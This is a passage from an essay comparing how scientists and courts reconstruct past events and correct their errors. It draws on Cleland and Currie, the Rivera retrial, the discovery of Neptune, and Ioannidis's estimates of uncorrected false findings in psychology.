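Geologists can also choose questions that the surviving traces will answer, while a court has to decide every charge that comes to trial. A bullet wound shows that somebody fired a gun, but it may not show whether they fired in self-defence. The meteorite's iridium has lasted for tens of millions of years, but a cleaner might wipe a robber's only fingerprint off a shop counter the same evening. Cleland accepts that traces never prove conclusively what happened, and we can't infer from her argument how often the traces needed to decide a criminal case survive.

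The philosopher Adrian Currie agrees that information about the past decays, but points out that scientists can fill gaps by using connections between facts. For example, if sauropods, the giant dinosaurs, were warm-blooded, they must have eaten enormous amounts. Lawyers can reason the same way. Edward Carter was in custody when the rape happened, which ruled him out regardless of what traces the rapist had left, but the court convicted him anyway.

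Cleland's account of how scientists handle awkward results also applies to prosecutors. When 19th-century astronomers noticed that Uranus was not following the orbit Newton's theory predicted, they kept the theory, gave up the assumption that Uranus was the outermost planet, and discovered Neptune. The prosecutors who retried Juan Rivera also kept their main theory, that he was guilty, and gave up the assumption that the semen came from the killer.

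Neither choice is unreasonable in itself, since the assumption may be false. But astronomers looked for the extra planet and found it. They later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain oddities in Mercury's orbit, and abandoned the idea because nobody could find it. If a prosecutor's theory requires an unknown sexual partner, investigators can look for him too, and the theory deserves much less weight if they do not find him.

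### Science leaves errors uncorrected too

The speed of light is a favorable example because physicists have measured it many times. Most scientific findings are checked far less often. Ioannidis (2012), in *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting*, argues that false findings can persist indefinitely if nobody tries to repeat the studies behind them.

John Ioannidis, a medical researcher, estimated what happens to published findings, using psychology as his main example. He drew on an estimate that assumes 10 per cent of the effects psychologists look for are real, and that a study detects a real one 35 per cent of the time. With the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, 1,000 studies would produce 35 true findings and 45 false ones, so 56 per cent of the findings would be false. He also drew on a search of leading journals since 1900, which found that only about 1 per cent of papers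 tried to repeat earlier work, and that entirely different researchers had done fewer than half of those repeats.

| Original finding | Later study got it right | Later study got it wrong | Nobody repeated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1% or less | Far below 1% | 43% |
| False | 1% or less | 2% | 53% |

On these figures, psychologists had corrected at most one false finding in 56, or about 2 per cent. Gross and colleagues estimate that officials had found 38 per cent of wrongful death sentences by 2004, so courts are not always worse than scientists at finding their own errors. However, condemned prisoners have lawyers looking for errors, while a forgotten psychology paper may not matter to anyone.

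Ioannidis presented these percentages as indicative. He thought unchallenged false findings could make up 30 to 95 per cent of the total, depending on the subject. The estimates date from 2012, and psychologists have since repeated many more studies.

The reasons he gives for the lack of correction resemble the reasons wrongful convictions go uncorrected. Researchers get little credit for checking other people's work, journals tend not to want such papers, and original data are often lost within a few years. The person who repeats a study is often the one who made the original claim and hopes to confirm it. A conviction integrity unit has a similar conflict of interest when it reviews its own office's cases.

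A neglected error is usually easier to correct in science than in court. Psychologists who doubt an experiment from 1990 can run it again with new volunteers, even if the original data are gone. Lawyers who doubt a conviction from that year need evidence that survives from the time, and once stored evidence is thrown away, there may be no way left to test the verdict.

### Verdicts, methods and error rates

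Courts can also learn from their mistakes without correcting them. As people learn more about a type of evidence, later trials may become more accurate without any change to the earlier verdicts that relied on it or any benefit to people already in prison.

Beliefs about a type of evidence can nearly meet the conditions of the theorems. Researchers can give examiners thousands of hairs from known people, or stage a theft in front of volunteers and ask them to identify the thief. The researchers know the right answer and can repeat the test as often as they like. DNA exonerations add real cases in which investigators know that a witness was mistaken or a confession was false, although these cases are not a random sample. Scientists have learned a great deal this way about hair comparison and eyewitnesses, even though courts have upheld old convictions that relied on discredited methods.

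The error rate of new trials is a separate matter. Police who test DNA before trial avoid some of their predecessors' mistakes. Judges who know more about false confessions may exclude some of them. But new kinds of evidence bring new errors, as in the Post Office prosecutions from 1999. And a fall in mistaken identifications in rape cases would not show that courts now make fewer mistakes about drugs or fraud.

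Nobody has measured the overall error rate over time, so there is no direct evidence of whether, or how much, it has fallen. The Virginia estimate depended on old samples that no one had tested for DNA. Police now test most useful samples before trial, so few untested ones are left for an independent check of recent verdicts.
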